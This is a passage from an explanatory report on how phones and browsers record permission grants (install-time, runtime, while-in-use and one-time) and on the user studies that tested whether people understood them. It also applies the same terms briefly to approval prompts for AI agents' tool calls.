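# Install-time, runtime and one-time permission grants on phones and in browsers, and what they suggest for AI agents

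## What is a permission grant, and what kinds are there?

A permission grant is a recorded decision that specifies which software may use a resource, what it may do with it, for how long and under what conditions. Phones and web browsers store these grants for location, the camera, the microphone, contacts, photos and files. When a map app first requests the phone's location and the owner taps "Allow", the operating system stores that answer. The next time the app requests the location, the system checks the stored answer and usually doesn't prompt the owner again.

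The operating system can do this because it controls the app's access to everything else on the phone. Android and iOS run each app in a sandbox, a closed compartment for the app's own code and files. To reach anything outside it, the app has to go through a system service, which checks the record of grants before returning any data. Browsers do much the same for websites, whose code can reach the camera or microphone only through the browser. People install software from strangers, and few could judge the code if they read it. Without the barrier, even a torch app could copy the address book.

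Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, Google's overview for programmers, lists two things that permissions protect: restricted data, such as the contact list, and restricted actions, such as recording audio or connecting to a paired device. An app can sometimes do its job without a grant. If it only needs a photograph, it can open the phone's camera app and receive the finished picture. Lake (2015) recommended this approach to Android developers in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*.

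### The five fields of a grant

Five fields describe any permission grant: who is asking, what action they want to take, which resource it involves, how long the grant lasts, and under what conditions it applies. The last four make up the grant's scope, or how much it covers.

The requester is the app as a whole. Most apps contain libraries from other companies, for advertising or for counting users, and a grant to the app also covers that code. The action here is reading a position. With text messages, it matters a good deal whether an app may receive them or send them. Android groups related permissions and presents them together, so one dialog can cover several actions. The resource is the phone's location, for which Android has separate "coarse" and "fine" permissions. The duration can range from a single session to the life of the phone. A typical condition is that the app must be in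 use when it reads the location.

The five fields leave out who made the decision, who is not always the phone's owner. Before Android 6.0, manufacturers and carriers could preinstall apps with permissions already granted without telling anyone, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*. Later versions still allow pre-granted permissions for core functions such as the default dialler. Apple's *iOS SDK Release Notes for iOS 6* list a "restricted" status for cases where the user can't change an app's access, for example because of parental controls.

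In every row of the table, the requester is the map app, the action is reading and the resource is the phone's location.

| Kind of grant | When the person decides | How long it lasts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install-time (Android 5.1 and earlier) | At installation, with everything else on the app's list | As long as the app stays installed | None |
| Runtime, "Allow" (Android 6.0 to 9) | When the running app requests location | Until someone revokes it | None |
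| While-in-use, "Allow While Using App" (iOS) | When the running app requests location | Until someone revokes it | The app must be in use |
| One-time, "Allow Once" (iOS) | When the running app requests location | Until the app is no longer in use | The app must be in use |

The usual names for these kinds of grant describe different properties. "Install-time" and "runtime" refer to when the person decides, "while-in-use" to a condition, and "one-time" and "persistent" to duration. A persistent grant stays in force until someone or something revokes it, and every row except "Allow Once" describes one. A runtime prompt can therefore produce a grant as broad as the old install-time list did. Once the person tapped "Allow" on Android 8, the map app could read their location day and night, just as it could on Android 5. The runtime prompt did let the person decide at a better moment, and refuse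 location but still have the app.

"Allow While Using App" also permits more than its name may suggest. According to *requestWhenInUseAuthorization()*, an Apple reference page for programmers, this authorization does not expire. The app also doesn't have to stay on the screen. In *What's New in Core Location*, a session at Apple's developer conference, Jensen and Rhee (2014) described a fitness app that keeps tracking a run while the runner switches to a music player. While-in-use access allows this if tracking began with the app open. The status bar shows that the app is still using location.

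The system also records refusals. One tap on "Don't Allow" stops an iPhone app from prompting for location again. On Android 11 and later, a second tap on "Deny" for the same permission has the same effect, according to Android Developers. Owners who change their minds have to allow the permission in settings.

### How the platforms arrived at these kinds

Google announced the development kit for Android 1.0 on 23 September 2008 (*Announcing the Android 1.0 SDK, release 1*, Android Developers Blog). In every version up to 5.1, people granted sensitive permissions when they installed or updated an app. *System Permissions*, a page of Android's older documentation, explains that the system did not check with the user once the app was running. An app could freely use any permission it held, and attempts to do anything else that required permission failed. *Exploring decision making with Android's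 runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) points out that people had to accept or refuse the whole list of permissions. If a new version of an app needed an extra permission, the update waited until the user accepted it.

Apple asked users for permission when an app needed it, at first only for location. iPhone apps could use location from iOS 2, and up to iOS 7 the system showed one dialog when an app first did so. Apple extended this method to contacts, calendars, reminders and photos in iOS 6, as AppAdvice's *New iOS Version Requires Apps To Receive Explicit Permission* reported on 14 June 2012. For contacts and calendars, Apple told developers that the system would prompt only the first time and reuse the answer afterwards. Researchers call this rule "ask on first use".

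Within a few years, location access exposed a weakness in that rule. An early iPhone user who tapped "OK" let an app know where the phone was while the app was open. In iOS 4, Apple let apps run in the background and added continuous background tracking and region monitoring, which wakes an app when the phone enters or leaves a chosen area. The same single authorization covered all of these uses. Jensen and Rhee acknowledged that the request had been clear when location was new, but that users now needed more clarity about when apps were using it. In 2014 they presented Apple's solution, which was to split the authorization in two in iOS 8. "When in use" was for apps that a person was plainly using, and "always" was for apps such as a home app that turns on the lights when the owner arrives.

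Google moved Android from install-time lists to runtime prompts with version 6.0, which Lake described to developers on 27 August 2015. The prompts appeared only if an app targeted the new version and ran on a phone that had it; otherwise the old list still applied. Permissions that people had granted under Android 5 stayed in force when they updated their phones, although they could now revoke them one by one. A phone with Android 6.0 could therefore hold decisions made under both systems, some of them from when refusing a permission meant going without the app.

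Android's location prompt remained all or nothing for another four years. In Android 9 and earlier, "Allow" gave an app access in both the foreground and the background, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Tristate location permissions*. Android 10 added the choice to allow location only while the app is in use. Google announced its release on 3 September 2019 in *Welcoming Android 10!* (Cuthbertson, 2019). Android's documentation is hard to reconcile on what happened to existing location grants at that upgrade. According to the Android Open Source Project's page on location, an existing "On" becomes while-in-use access, but according to its general page on runtime permissions, apps keep the permissions people had given them.

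The one-time grant appeared in the same month. Apple (2019) promised a "one-time location option" in its 3 June preview of iOS 13, which iPhone owners could install from 19 September. *How to navigate new privacy features in Apple iPhone update* (Jesdanun, 2019), an Associated Press report from that day, presented "Allow Once" as a way to try an app before giving it longer access. Apple's *Location Services White Paper* (2019) likewise describes it as a way to sample an app's location features during a first session. Both sources treat a one-time grant mainly as a trial before a lasting decision. But someone who distrusts an app, or needs it only twice a year, can choose "Allow Once" every time and never make a lasting decision.

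Google followed with Android 11 on 8 September 2020 (Cuthbertson, 2020, *Turning it up to 11*). Its one-time grant, "Only this time", covers the microphone and the camera as well as location. The two systems have different rules for when a one-time grant ends. Android 11 also made background location harder to obtain. An app must first get foreground access and then make a separate request, and the system sends the user to the settings to grant it. The same release added auto-reset, which automatically removes permissions from an app that the user has not opened for some months.

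### Low-risk and "dangerous" permissions on Android

Android shows runtime prompts for only some permissions. Google assigns each permission a protection level, which determines whether the user sees a prompt.

"Normal" permissions, such as the Android Open Source Project's example of changing the wallpaper, carry little risk to the user or to other apps. Android grants them automatically at installation, without a prompt. Version 6.0 did not change this, so install-time permissions still exist. The term once meant a list that users had to accept, but for current apps it means a notice on the app's store page, which few people have any reason to open.

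Google labels a permission "dangerous" if it gives an app access to private data, such as the user's calendar, or control over the device. These are the permissions that need a runtime prompt. The label describes the permission's protection level and doesn't imply that the app is harmful, since even a good calendar app needs a dangerous permission. The two smaller classes are "signature" and "special" permissions. Android grants a signature permission only to an app signed with the same certificate as the app or operating system that defined the permission. Special permissions guard particularly powerful actions, such as drawing over other apps, and users turn them on from a separate page in the settings.

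How much the prompts protect users depends on which permissions Google classifies as low-risk. Internet access is one of them, so an app can open network connections without asking the user. That is reasonable on its own, because nearly every app needs the network and a prompt would teach people nothing. But once a user has allowed an app to read their contacts, the app can send them to a server without another prompt, because the permission covers only access to the data and not what the app does with it afterwards.

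### Three ideas from research on permissions

A prompt for permission to change the wallpaper would protect very little, and it would add to habituation, the fall in attention to a prompt after many repetitions. Someone who has tapped "Allow" on forty similar dialogs may tap it on the next one before reading which app is requesting which permission. Needless prompts therefore make the important ones less effective, which is the usual argument against asking about everything.

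Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the rights its task requires. A map app needs the phone's location to draw a route but does not need the calendar, so it should not have access to the calendar, however trustworthy its makers are. Google gives app developers much the same advice under the name of data minimization, but Bonné and colleagues cite earlier research showing that developers often departed from the principle, intentionally or by mistake.

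According to contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of its context. A driver who asks for directions expects the map app to use the car's position. But passing that position to an insurer who wants to know where the driver spends the night breaks the norms under which the driver shared it. A grant that names only an app and a resource does not distinguish between these two flows.

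### AI agents, tool calls and approval prompts

Permission terms have since come to be used for AI agents too. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks for a user. A tool call is one action the agent requests, such as running a command, reading a file or sending a message. An approval prompt is a request for the user to allow or deny a tool call before it runs, and it often includes the options "allow once" and "always allow". The same five fields describe the user's answer. If a user lets a coding agent delete files in one folder until the session ends, the requester is the agent, the action is deletion, the resource is the set of files, the duration is the session, and the condition is that the files are in that folder.

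## Did people read and understand install-time permission lists?

Most people neither read nor understood install-time permission lists. The main evidence comes from studies American researchers ran between 2011 and 2013, when Android still relied on these lists.

In 2011, an app's first page in the Android Market, Google's official store, showed a description, screenshots, user reviews and a "Download" button. Pressing the button opened a second page, which listed the app's permissions. Each permission had a category heading in large type, such as "Services that cost you money", and a label in small type, such as "Send SMS messages". Tapping the label opened a longer explanation, which for some permissions described how a malicious app could abuse them.

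The developer listed the permissions in a file packaged with the app, and the user could only accept the whole list or cancel. Google asked at installation to avoid habituating people with frequent prompts. That explains why there was only one screen, but not why users couldn't refuse individual permissions on it.

### The survey and the coffee-shop interviews

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether the lists worked as warnings. They used a model by the warning researcher Wogalter, in which a person must notice a warning, keep attending to it, understand it, believe it, care about the risk, and then act. A failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. The team did not study belief or motivation, because most people had already failed to pay attention to the lists or understand them.

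In September 2011 the researchers advertised a survey inside Android apps in the United States and Canada, offering a free song as a reward, and received 308 valid responses. Asked what they had looked at before their last download, 17.5% of respondents said permissions and 71% said reviews of some kind. The figure for permissions could be too high because some people exaggerate their caution, or too low because others may read the list without knowing that its entries are called permissions.

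The following month, the team therefore watched people install an app. They met 25 Android users in a coffee shop, introduced themselves as computer science students and did not mention security. Each participant looked for a coupon app on their own phone and talked through the choice. After the participant passed the permissions page, the interviewer asked what was on it. The team excluded one person who had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four (17%) had looked at the permissions. Ten (42%) had not looked but knew that the page listed them. The other ten (42%) did not know that the list existed, including two who thought they were accepting legal terms.

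Both figures are 17%, but the interview sample is too small to show that the true rates are that close. Four people out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 5% and 37%. Still, only a minority read the list under either method, and the interviews also suggest how some people came to ignore it. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suspected habituation, since about 90% of apps came with permission warnings. One woman had worried about location access until she saw many apps request it.

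In the survey's comprehension test, each person saw three permissions, picked at random from eleven, and chose what each one allowed an app to do. Only 8 of 302 people (2.6%, reported as 3%) answered all three questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. By that standard, 21% of answers were right, but 53% contained at least one correct option. The camera question was especially hard because all four options were correct. The researchers learned after writing it that any app could already view and edit stored photos without permission. The 3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many people had some idea what the permissions meant.

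The interviews gave participants a better chance to show what they understood. Each participant opened the permission list of an app they had recently used, read the entries aloud and explained them. On average, they explained 39% correctly. None of the 20 people whose list included "Read phone state and identity" explained it completely and correctly, and several thought the app could listen to their calls.

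The interviewers then asked whether the app could send text messages without the owner's knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. Eleven people wrongly believed that their app could, some of them because it had network access. One of the eleven had written Android software but did not know whether texting had its own permission. To conclude from a list that an app *cannot* do something, a person has to know which permissions are missing from it, and Android 2.2 had 134 permissions in total.

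### The minority who used the lists

Five of the 25 participants both knew about the permissions and explained at least 70% of them correctly. Two of those five had also cancelled an installation because of what they read. In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had done this at least once, but they answered that question just after the permissions quiz, and "yes" was the first option. When interviewers asked people to describe what had happened, five of the 25 could describe such a cancellation.

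These five and the five who understood the permissions were not the same people. Two who had rejected apps over permissions explained them very badly, and one of the two could not explain any correctly. Wogalter's steps therefore describe what an *informed* decision requires, but people can also act on a list they misunderstand and reject a harmless app.

Felt and colleagues hoped that a small group of careful readers might protect everyone else by writing reviews. The idea had some support, since 22 of the 25 participants read reviews while choosing an app, and six had learned about permissions from reviews or news reports. But reviewers could see only what an app was allowed to do. Android had no built-in way to check what an app did with its permissions, and none of the careful readers had the technical training to use research tools that could check this.

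### Lists with more on them than the apps needed

Careful readers also saw permission requests that served no purpose. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) introduced Stowaway, a tool that compared the permissions an app requested with those its code could use. Google's documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 of the functions Android offered to programmers, so the researchers ran automated tests on a modified copy of Android, recorded each permission check, and found requirements for 1,259 functions. Stowaway then searched the code of 940 apps for calls to those functions.

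About a third of the apps requested at least one permission they did not need. When the researchers checked 40 apps by hand, 3 of Stowaway's 42 warnings proved false, so the estimate is fairly sound. The excess was usually small. Among the over-requesting apps that Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had one unnecessary permission and only 6% had more than four.

Much of this over-requesting came from developers' confusion. Of the apps that requested the camera permission needlessly, 81% only opened the phone's own camera app, which requires no permission. Other developers had copied bad advice from message boards or left in a permission they had used for testing. Some may have over-requested on purpose, so that later updates would not have to wait for the user's approval.

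Whatever their cause, unnecessary requests made the list longer and gave people more practice in accepting entries they did not understand. One of the most common was for phone state and identity, which appeared in 13% of the over-requesting apps and which no interview participant could fully explain. Stowaway could not measure whether a permission served the user. If an app read someone's location only to choose advertisements, the tool counted the request as necessary because the app's code used the permission.

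### Was the moment, the wording or the lack of choice to blame?

People may have ignored the lists because they appeared at the wrong moment, because they were poorly worded, or because anyone who wanted the app had no real choice. All three explanations can be true, but each calls for a different fix.

The argument against the timing of install-time lists is that they appeared after the person had pressed "Download", and so after they had chosen the app. *A Conundrum of Permissions* (Kelley, Consolvo and colleagues, 2012) used twenty interviews to explore what people thought of the lists, but did not measure attention or behaviour. *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh, 2013) reported an experiment on what people did. Participants in the laboratory sessions spent between 4 and 47 minutes choosing apps but looked at the permissions display for an average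 of 3.19 seconds.

The researchers designed a replacement called Privacy Facts, a short checklist of the kinds of information an app collects, placed on the app's main page between the description and the reviews. They asked 366 people online to choose one app from each of six pairs, in which one app requested fewer permissions than the other. One group saw the usual list after pressing "Download", another saw the checklist, and a third saw the usual list on the main page. The third group helps separate the effect of when people saw the list from the effect of its wording. The table shows the share of people who chose the app with fewer permissions.

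| Pair of apps | Old list, after "Download" | Old list, on the main page | Privacy Facts, on the main page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | 41% | 50% | 61% |
| Calorie tracker | 56% | 73% | 73% |
| Twitter app | 25% | 35% | 53% |
| Document scanner | 73% | 63% | 60% |
| Streaming music | 18% | 23% | 29% |
| Flight tracker | 41% | 37% | 35% |

Moving the old list helped in four of the six pairs. For the calorie trackers, it helped as much as the new checklist did. For the word games, Twitter apps and music apps, it accounted for between a third and half of the improvement, and the new format accounted for the rest. Kelley and colleagues also concluded that position alone did not explain the result. But the 366 participants were divided among three displays, so a difference of nine or ten points in a single pair could be chance. The results were reversed for the other two pairs, the flight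 trackers and the document scanners. The researchers had given the flight trackers different star ratings, which may have outweighed privacy, but the document scanners had no such difference.

Installation can also be the wrong time to ask because nobody has yet used the feature that needs the permission. Felt and colleagues made this criticism, but they did not test a later prompt, and they knew of studies in which people clicked through security dialogs that interrupted a task. More recent work suggests that people make much of the decision before either installation or a later prompt. In *From Discovery to Decisions*, Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American Android users and found that a friend's recommendation, for example, could build enough trust to override later doubts about a permission.

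Poor wording has the most direct evidence. The coffee-shop participants who explained permissions aloud were giving the list their full attention, for an app they knew, and still got most of it wrong, so seeing the list at a better moment could not have helped them. When they overestimated what a permission allowed, the large category heading was nearly always the reason. One man concluded that the app could see his passwords because the permission to read his contact list came under "Your personal information". Because the heading for "Directly call phone numbers" mentioned services that cost money, almost as many people in the survey thought the permission let an app charge their credit card as knew that it let the app place calls.

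Felt and colleagues proposed more precise headings, labels that name the risk to the user, and no warnings for low-risk permissions. Better labels would not have solved the problem of missing permissions, so for that they wanted a list short enough to remember. Understanding remained poor after Android changed when it asked for permissions. Riyadh and colleagues cite a later study in which only 6.1% of users understood what Android's permission groups covered.

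A person could always cancel an installation, but to see another app's permission list they had to go back through two screens, open that app and press "Download" again. In *Choice Architecture and Smartphone Privacy*, Egelman, Felt and Wagner (2012) removed that effort by showing 483 people four similar apps side by side. The cheapest, at $0.49, requested internet access, location and audio recording. The most expensive, at $1.99, requested only internet access, and a quarter of the participants said they would buy it. In a second experiment, the researchers showed 353 Android users a single app and asked how much money they would want to install and use it. People wanted more if the app requested their contacts, but requests for location or photos made no measurable difference.

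Egelman and colleagues treated the results as upper limits because the two experiments differed in more than the chance to compare, and the first recorded what people said they would buy. Momenzadeh and Camp (2019) found a similar effect in *A Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choice in the Presence of Risk*. They added risk ratings to a copy of Google's store on a tablet, and their sixty participants tended to choose lower-risk apps even when these had worse user ratings or fewer downloads.

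In all these experiments, people still had to accept all of an app's permissions or not choose the app. They used the permission information when they could see it while comparing apps and had an acceptable alternative. When one music service was a famous brand, at least 71% chose the app that requested more permissions, whichever display they saw. The lack of a comparable alternative therefore explains a good deal of why people accept apps that request more permissions. None of the experiments shows whether people would have read the lists more carefully if they could have refused individual permissions.

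Felt and colleagues advised against letting people refuse individual permissions until they understood permissions better, because the option would complicate the screen without giving them more control. Google introduced it anyway in Android 6.0, along with runtime prompts. According to Help Net Security's *Google Play Store's privacy practices still confuse Android users*, people who see an app's permission list in the store still often assume they must grant everything on it for the app to run.

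## Did runtime prompts lead to better decisions?

Runtime prompts let people refuse a permission and still use the app, and many did. Whether they made better decisions depends on how "better" is measured. People might refuse more requests, understand more of what they allow, give answers closer to their own preferences, or regret fewer answers later. Someone can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a person who denies every request may regret it when a map app can't find their location.

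Most of the evidence comes from four studies. Bonné and colleagues followed 157 Americans with Android 6.0 or later for six weeks. In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) ran a similar study for 30 days in ten countries and regions. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested people's understanding of the prompts. In *I do (not) need that Feature!*, Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024) tracked the permission settings of 132 people for two weeks and quizzed them about what they had allowed. Three of the four have co-authors at Google.

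| Study | Refusals | Understanding | Match with preferences | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonné and colleagues | On people's own phones | Not measured | Reasons, and whether people minded granting | Comfort with past grants |
| Cao and colleagues | On people's own phones | Only whether people expected a request | Reasons, comfort, wish for a temporary grant | Not measured |
| Shen and colleagues | In simulated requests | What each permission covers | Not measured | Not measured |
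| Prange and colleagues | Settings, not answers to prompts | Whether people knew what apps could reach | Reasons for changing a setting | Permissions later removed |

### How often people refused, and why

Refusals are harder to record than grants because a new app's runtime permissions start out denied, so the settings look the same whether the owner refused a request or never saw one. To record refusals, Bonné and colleagues used a research app, Paco, that ran as an accessibility service, the Android feature behind screen readers. Paco read each permission dialog, recorded the answer and, at most three times a day, asked the participant for their reasons. The researchers did not mention privacy until the final survey. The method selects for people who tolerate monitoring. Of the 193 recruits, 34 never finished the setup, and two more dropped out over the access that Paco needed.

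The participants made 2,676 decisions, nearly all in runtime prompts, and 16% were denials. About half of the participants denied at least one request. They were most likely to deny access to the microphone (23%) and much less likely to deny access to the calendar (10%). Women denied 20% of requests and men 11%.

Participants could choose several reasons for each decision. The most common reason for denying a request was that the app shouldn't need the permission, which they gave for 41% of denials. Almost as often, they expected the app to work without it or knew they could grant it later. When they allowed a request, 68% of the time they wanted a feature that required it, and 32% of the time they trusted the developer. Wanting the dialog to go away was a reason for 10% of grants and 13% of denials, so impatience led to both answers. People seem to have thought about what the app was for,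 which is what a prompt at the moment of use should encourage. But they chose their reasons from a list after answering, and "I want to use a specific feature" is an easy option to select, so these figures may overstate how much thought they gave the decision.

Participants named permissions as a factor in their choice of app for only 5% of installations, perhaps because they knew they could decide later. In the experiments by Kelley and colleagues and by Egelman and colleagues, people used permission information when they could compare apps, but a runtime prompt appears only after they have chosen one.

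Cao and colleagues used online advertisements to recruit people for a similar research app, PrivaDroid. The 1,719 who stayed for 30 days made 36,152 decisions and denied 16.7% of requests. Another 2,207 joined but left early. *A Large Scale Study on the Interplay between Users Behaviors, Expectations* (Cao, 2020), a thesis on the same project, reports 1,780 participants and 36,095 decisions. The thesis has more participants but fewer decisions, so the difference can't be explained just by participants being removed before publication. This report uses the paper's figures because the paper came later and went through peer review.

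The 16% denial rate comes from Americans alone, while the 16.7% rate comes from participants in ten countries and regions. Cao and colleagues concluded from the similar rates that overall behaviour had changed little in three years, but American participants in PrivaDroid denied only 12.0% of requests. Argentinians denied 25.0%. The next table compares only American participants.

| Permission | Denial rate, Bonné and colleagues | Denial rate, Americans in Cao and colleagues |
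|---|---|---|
| Location | 15% | 8.5% |
| Camera | 15% | 11% |
| Phone | 19% | 12.6% |
| SMS | 10% | 15.6% |
| Calendar | 10% | 21.7% |

Denial rates rose for SMS and the calendar, but the earlier rates for those two are based on fewer than 15 denials each. Rates fell for location and the camera, which apps request far more often. If anything, then, Americans refused less often in the later study. This may reflect who took part rather than any change in habits, because the two studies recruited participants very differently.

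People who deny few permission requests may still care about privacy. Cao and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on privacy attitudes and looked at the 1,027 who had made more than ten decisions. Of these, 29% cared a good deal about privacy but denied fewer requests than average. People with high privacy scores were also somewhat better at predicting which permissions an app would request. They may choose their apps carefully and so have less to refuse, though the researchers say establishing that would require another study.

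### Did the answers match what people wanted?

Under contextual integrity, people should object more to requests that do not fit what they think an app is for. Cao and colleagues tested something close to this in the PrivaDroid study by asking participants, just after they had answered a prompt, whether they had expected it. Participants denied 12.2% of the requests they had expected and 26.9% of those they had not. The difference held after the researchers controlled for country, age, permission type and whether the developer had explained the request.

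The order of the questions may exaggerate the effect, because someone who has just refused a request has a reason to call it unexpected. PrivaDroid also asked people what they expected when they installed an app, before any prompt appeared. By that measure the gap was much smaller, with people refusing 10.2% of the requests they had expected and 14.2% of those they hadn't. The early measure has its own weakness, because most of the permissions people expected at installation were never requested. In a quarter of the cases where PrivaDroid had both answers, people hadn't expected the request at installation but did by the time it appeared. Using the app had presumably shown them why it needed the permission, which supports asking later.

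Even so, people allowed 73% of the requests that surprised them. Those grants made up about a fifth of all the decisions that PrivaDroid followed with a survey. Some of the surprises may have been welcome, but the study by Bonné and colleagues suggests that people sometimes allowed more than they wanted to. After 10% of grants, its participants indicated that they minded giving the app access. The researchers suspect that some people gave in because they thought the app wouldn't work otherwise.

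Part of the mismatch came from the options the prompts offered. After 24% of grants, PrivaDroid participants said they would have preferred to grant the permission temporarily, and they said so more often when they felt uncomfortable. Most of their phones had no such option. About 11% of participants had Android 10, and two thirds of the location grants on those phones were for while-in-use access only. People denied location requests about as often on Android 10 (17%) as on older versions (15%). They seem to have chosen the narrower grant mostly instead of a full one, so many people who tapped "Allow" on older phones probably gave more access than they would have if they had been offered the narrower grant.

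Regret is harder to measure. At the end of the six weeks, Bonné and colleagues asked participants about permissions that their apps already held, and in 29% of cases people were "not at all comfortable" with the access. This figure is hard to compare with the 10% who minded at the time, because the final survey described the data, such as the person's pictures, instead of naming the permission, such as "storage". It also covered apps that people had installed before the study began. Discomfort was greatest for storage and least for location, which suggests that some people were learning for the first time what they had allowed.

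### What people understood of the prompts

A runtime prompt gives less information than the old list did, because it describes a whole group of permissions in one short sentence. Shen and colleagues recruited 359 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, showed each of them four such prompts, and asked what the app could do if they agreed. Only 22 people (6.1%) answered all four questions correctly. Riyadh and colleagues cite this figure, which combines Android and iPhone users. Among Android users alone, it was 3.9%.

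In the 2011 survey by Felt and colleagues, the figure was 2.6%. The questions and samples differed too much for a direct comparison. At most, the two results show that nearly everyone failed a strict test both before and after the change.

Understanding varied widely between permissions. On Android, 80.5% of answers about the location permission were fully correct, compared with only about 10% for the phone permission. The phone prompt mentioned making and managing calls, but three quarters of respondents did not realise that the app could also read the phone's unique ID, which can be used to track its owner. More than a third wrongly thought that camera access included existing pictures. Shen and colleagues suggest that people misunderstand broad permission groups more often. That is plausible for the phone permission, but the correlation they report could easily be due to chance.

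Clearer wording seems to help. About 83% of iPhone users understood that "Always Allow" let an app read their location in the background. Shen and colleagues contrast this with a 2013 finding that only 17% of users knew that apps in the background could have the same access as apps on the screen. By the later survey, the dialog had a separate button for access only while the app was in use, so people could tell from the options that background access existed.

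In a second survey, of 1,200 people, those who understood a permission allowed it less often in five of six comparisons. The differences ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points, though only three were statistically significant. The requests came from three invented apps: a restaurant finder that wanted contacts, a ride-sharing app that wanted the calendar and an energy company's app that wanted location. If better understanding makes people more cautious, a high grant rate may be partly due to people not knowing what a permission covers.

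The same people then answered each request again with one extra piece of information. They rated it most helpful to know whether the app would use the data in the background, and least helpful to know what share of other users had allowed the request. Unfavourable information changed more answers than favourable information. Even the share of other users had a strong effect. When respondents read that only 10% of users had granted access, between 29% and 58% of those who had first allowed the request changed their answer, depending on the app and the phone. Showing people the same request twice with one line added encourages them to reconsider, so the same information in a real prompt would probably change fewer answers.

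### What people knew about permissions already granted

Most runtime grants are persistent, so people need some idea of what they have allowed to correct a mistake. In April and May 2022, Prange and colleagues regularly asked participants, most of them young Europeans, whether a particular app on their phone currently had a certain permission. When the app had the permission, 49% of answers were correct, 21% were wrong and 30% were "I don't know". When it did not, only 34% were correct. Excluding the "I don't know" answers, people were right 70% of the time about permissions an app had and 53% of the time about those it lacked, the latter barely better than guessing.

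These results probably understate how well people remember their own decisions. The research app checked the settings every two hours but did not read the dialogs, so it counted a permission as denied even if no prompt had appeared and the participant had no decision to remember. Participants also had 99 apps on average, so they had many settings to remember. Still, in a fifth of the questions about permissions that apps held, the owner thought the app had no access, and that matters whatever the cause.

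Over the two weeks, the research app recorded participants removing 1,802 permissions and adding 1,064. These totals overstate the number of decisions, because switching off location, for example, removes both "coarse" and "fine" access. Participants explained 682 of the removals. They said they didn't need the feature for about half of these, mentioned privacy for 31%, and said they hadn't thought about it for 20%.

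Android itself may have removed some of the permissions, since half of the participants had versions with auto-reset and one-time grants. Prange and colleagues checked for one-time grants by looking for permissions that were repeatedly turned on and off. They found none, but this check would miss someone who used "Only this time" once. Being asked regularly about permissions may also have led participants to check their settings. Most of those who had used Android's permission manager before the study said they opened it less than once a month. Shen and colleagues interviewed 20 people, only two of whom regularly reviewed their permissions, but five quickly found something unexpected when the researchers had them look.

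### Apps that kept the old list

Runtime prompts could help only if apps used them, and developers could delay the switch by not targeting Android 6.0 or later. Between June and September 2018, three years after Google introduced the prompts, Shen and colleagues collected app settings from 4,636 users of their permission-checking app. Of these users, 61.8% had at least one app that still received its permissions at install time.

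Developers were still maintaining most of these apps. Of the 40 most common, 28 had received an update within the previous three months, and only two had gone more than two years without one. Their developers had not adopted the prompts, perhaps because they saw no benefit in the extra work or because they wanted to keep access that users could otherwise refuse. An app's version number does not show which reason applied.

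Many users did not notice the difference. In the survey, 38.3% of Android users who saw the installation notice for such an app thought the app would ask again later. People could also remove these apps' permissions in the settings, but only one user of the permission checker had done so, even though these users had sought out a tool of that kind. Google later fixed most of this problem. Android 10 let people review an old app's permissions when they first opened it, and from November 2019 Google's store required new apps and updates to target Android 9 or later.

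### Why there is no clean before-and-after test

A fair test would compare the same people using the same apps under install-time and runtime permissions. Between 2011 and 2022, the people who owned Android phones changed, developers rewrote their apps, and Android began asking about groups of permissions instead of single ones. Earlier studies measured whether people paid attention to a list of permissions, while later ones measured how people answered prompts on their own phones. For a few years the same phones held apps of both kinds, but comparing those apps would not be a fair test either, because developers had chosen which ones to convert and the two sets were not alike.

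Bonné and colleagues compared their results with a 2015 study in which Wijesekera and colleagues showed 36 people screenshots from moments when apps had used their data. In the 2015 study, 80% wanted to block at least one use, while in the later study 49% denied at least one request. Bonné and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may have become more comfortable with granting permissions. However, the 2015 participants were judging repeated uses of their data after the fact, and their refusals were hypothetical, so they could not stop an app from working.

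The case that runtime prompts led to better decisions is strongest for how well decisions matched people's preferences, and it does not depend on comparing studies. People refused about one request in six, mostly for reasons related to what the app needed or what they used it for, and they could still use the app, which they would have had to give up on Android 5. The improvement was incomplete because people also allowed requests they minded and often wanted a shorter grant than the prompt offered. Refusals certainly increased, but this is weak evidence of better decisions because the old system did not let people refuse single permissions. There is no good evidence that understanding improved in general. It is also unknown whether people regret fewer decisions, because none of these studies has a figure for regret under the install-time lists.

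## What goes wrong when a system remembers the first answer?

A user who answers a runtime prompt sees one request, but the answer can cover thousands of later ones. Under an ask-on-first-use policy, each time an app calls a function that returns protected data, the system checks for a stored answer for that app and permission, and shows a prompt only if there is none.

Suppose a weather app gets permission to read the phone's location for a local forecast. The same answer lets it read the location at three in the morning, with the screen off, for an advertiser. If the owner would have refused that use, the stored answer is wrong. A stored refusal can also be wrong, as when someone denies a messaging app the microphone during a meeting and wants to record a voice message an hour later.

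### Why a prompt at every access would not work

A prompt at every access would avoid both errors, but apps access protected data far too often for that to be practical. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people phones running a modified Android 4.1 to use as their main phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, or more than 100,000 per person per day.

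Many of these requests were harmless. The most common was a check on whether the phone had a network connection, which Facebook's app made almost five times a second at its peak. Even excluding the harmless requests, apps on the average phone read the location, text messages or browser history, or sent a text, 5,111 times a day. Asking the user each time would mean a prompt every 17 seconds, day and night, and users would soon be so used to the prompts that their answers would be worthless.

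Often nobody would be there to answer, either. The screen was off for 60% of the 27 million requests, and for three quarters of them the owner had no sign that the app was running. Android showed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests because apps usually worked out the location in other ways, such as from nearby mobile masts or wifi networks.

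### Which requests people would have blocked

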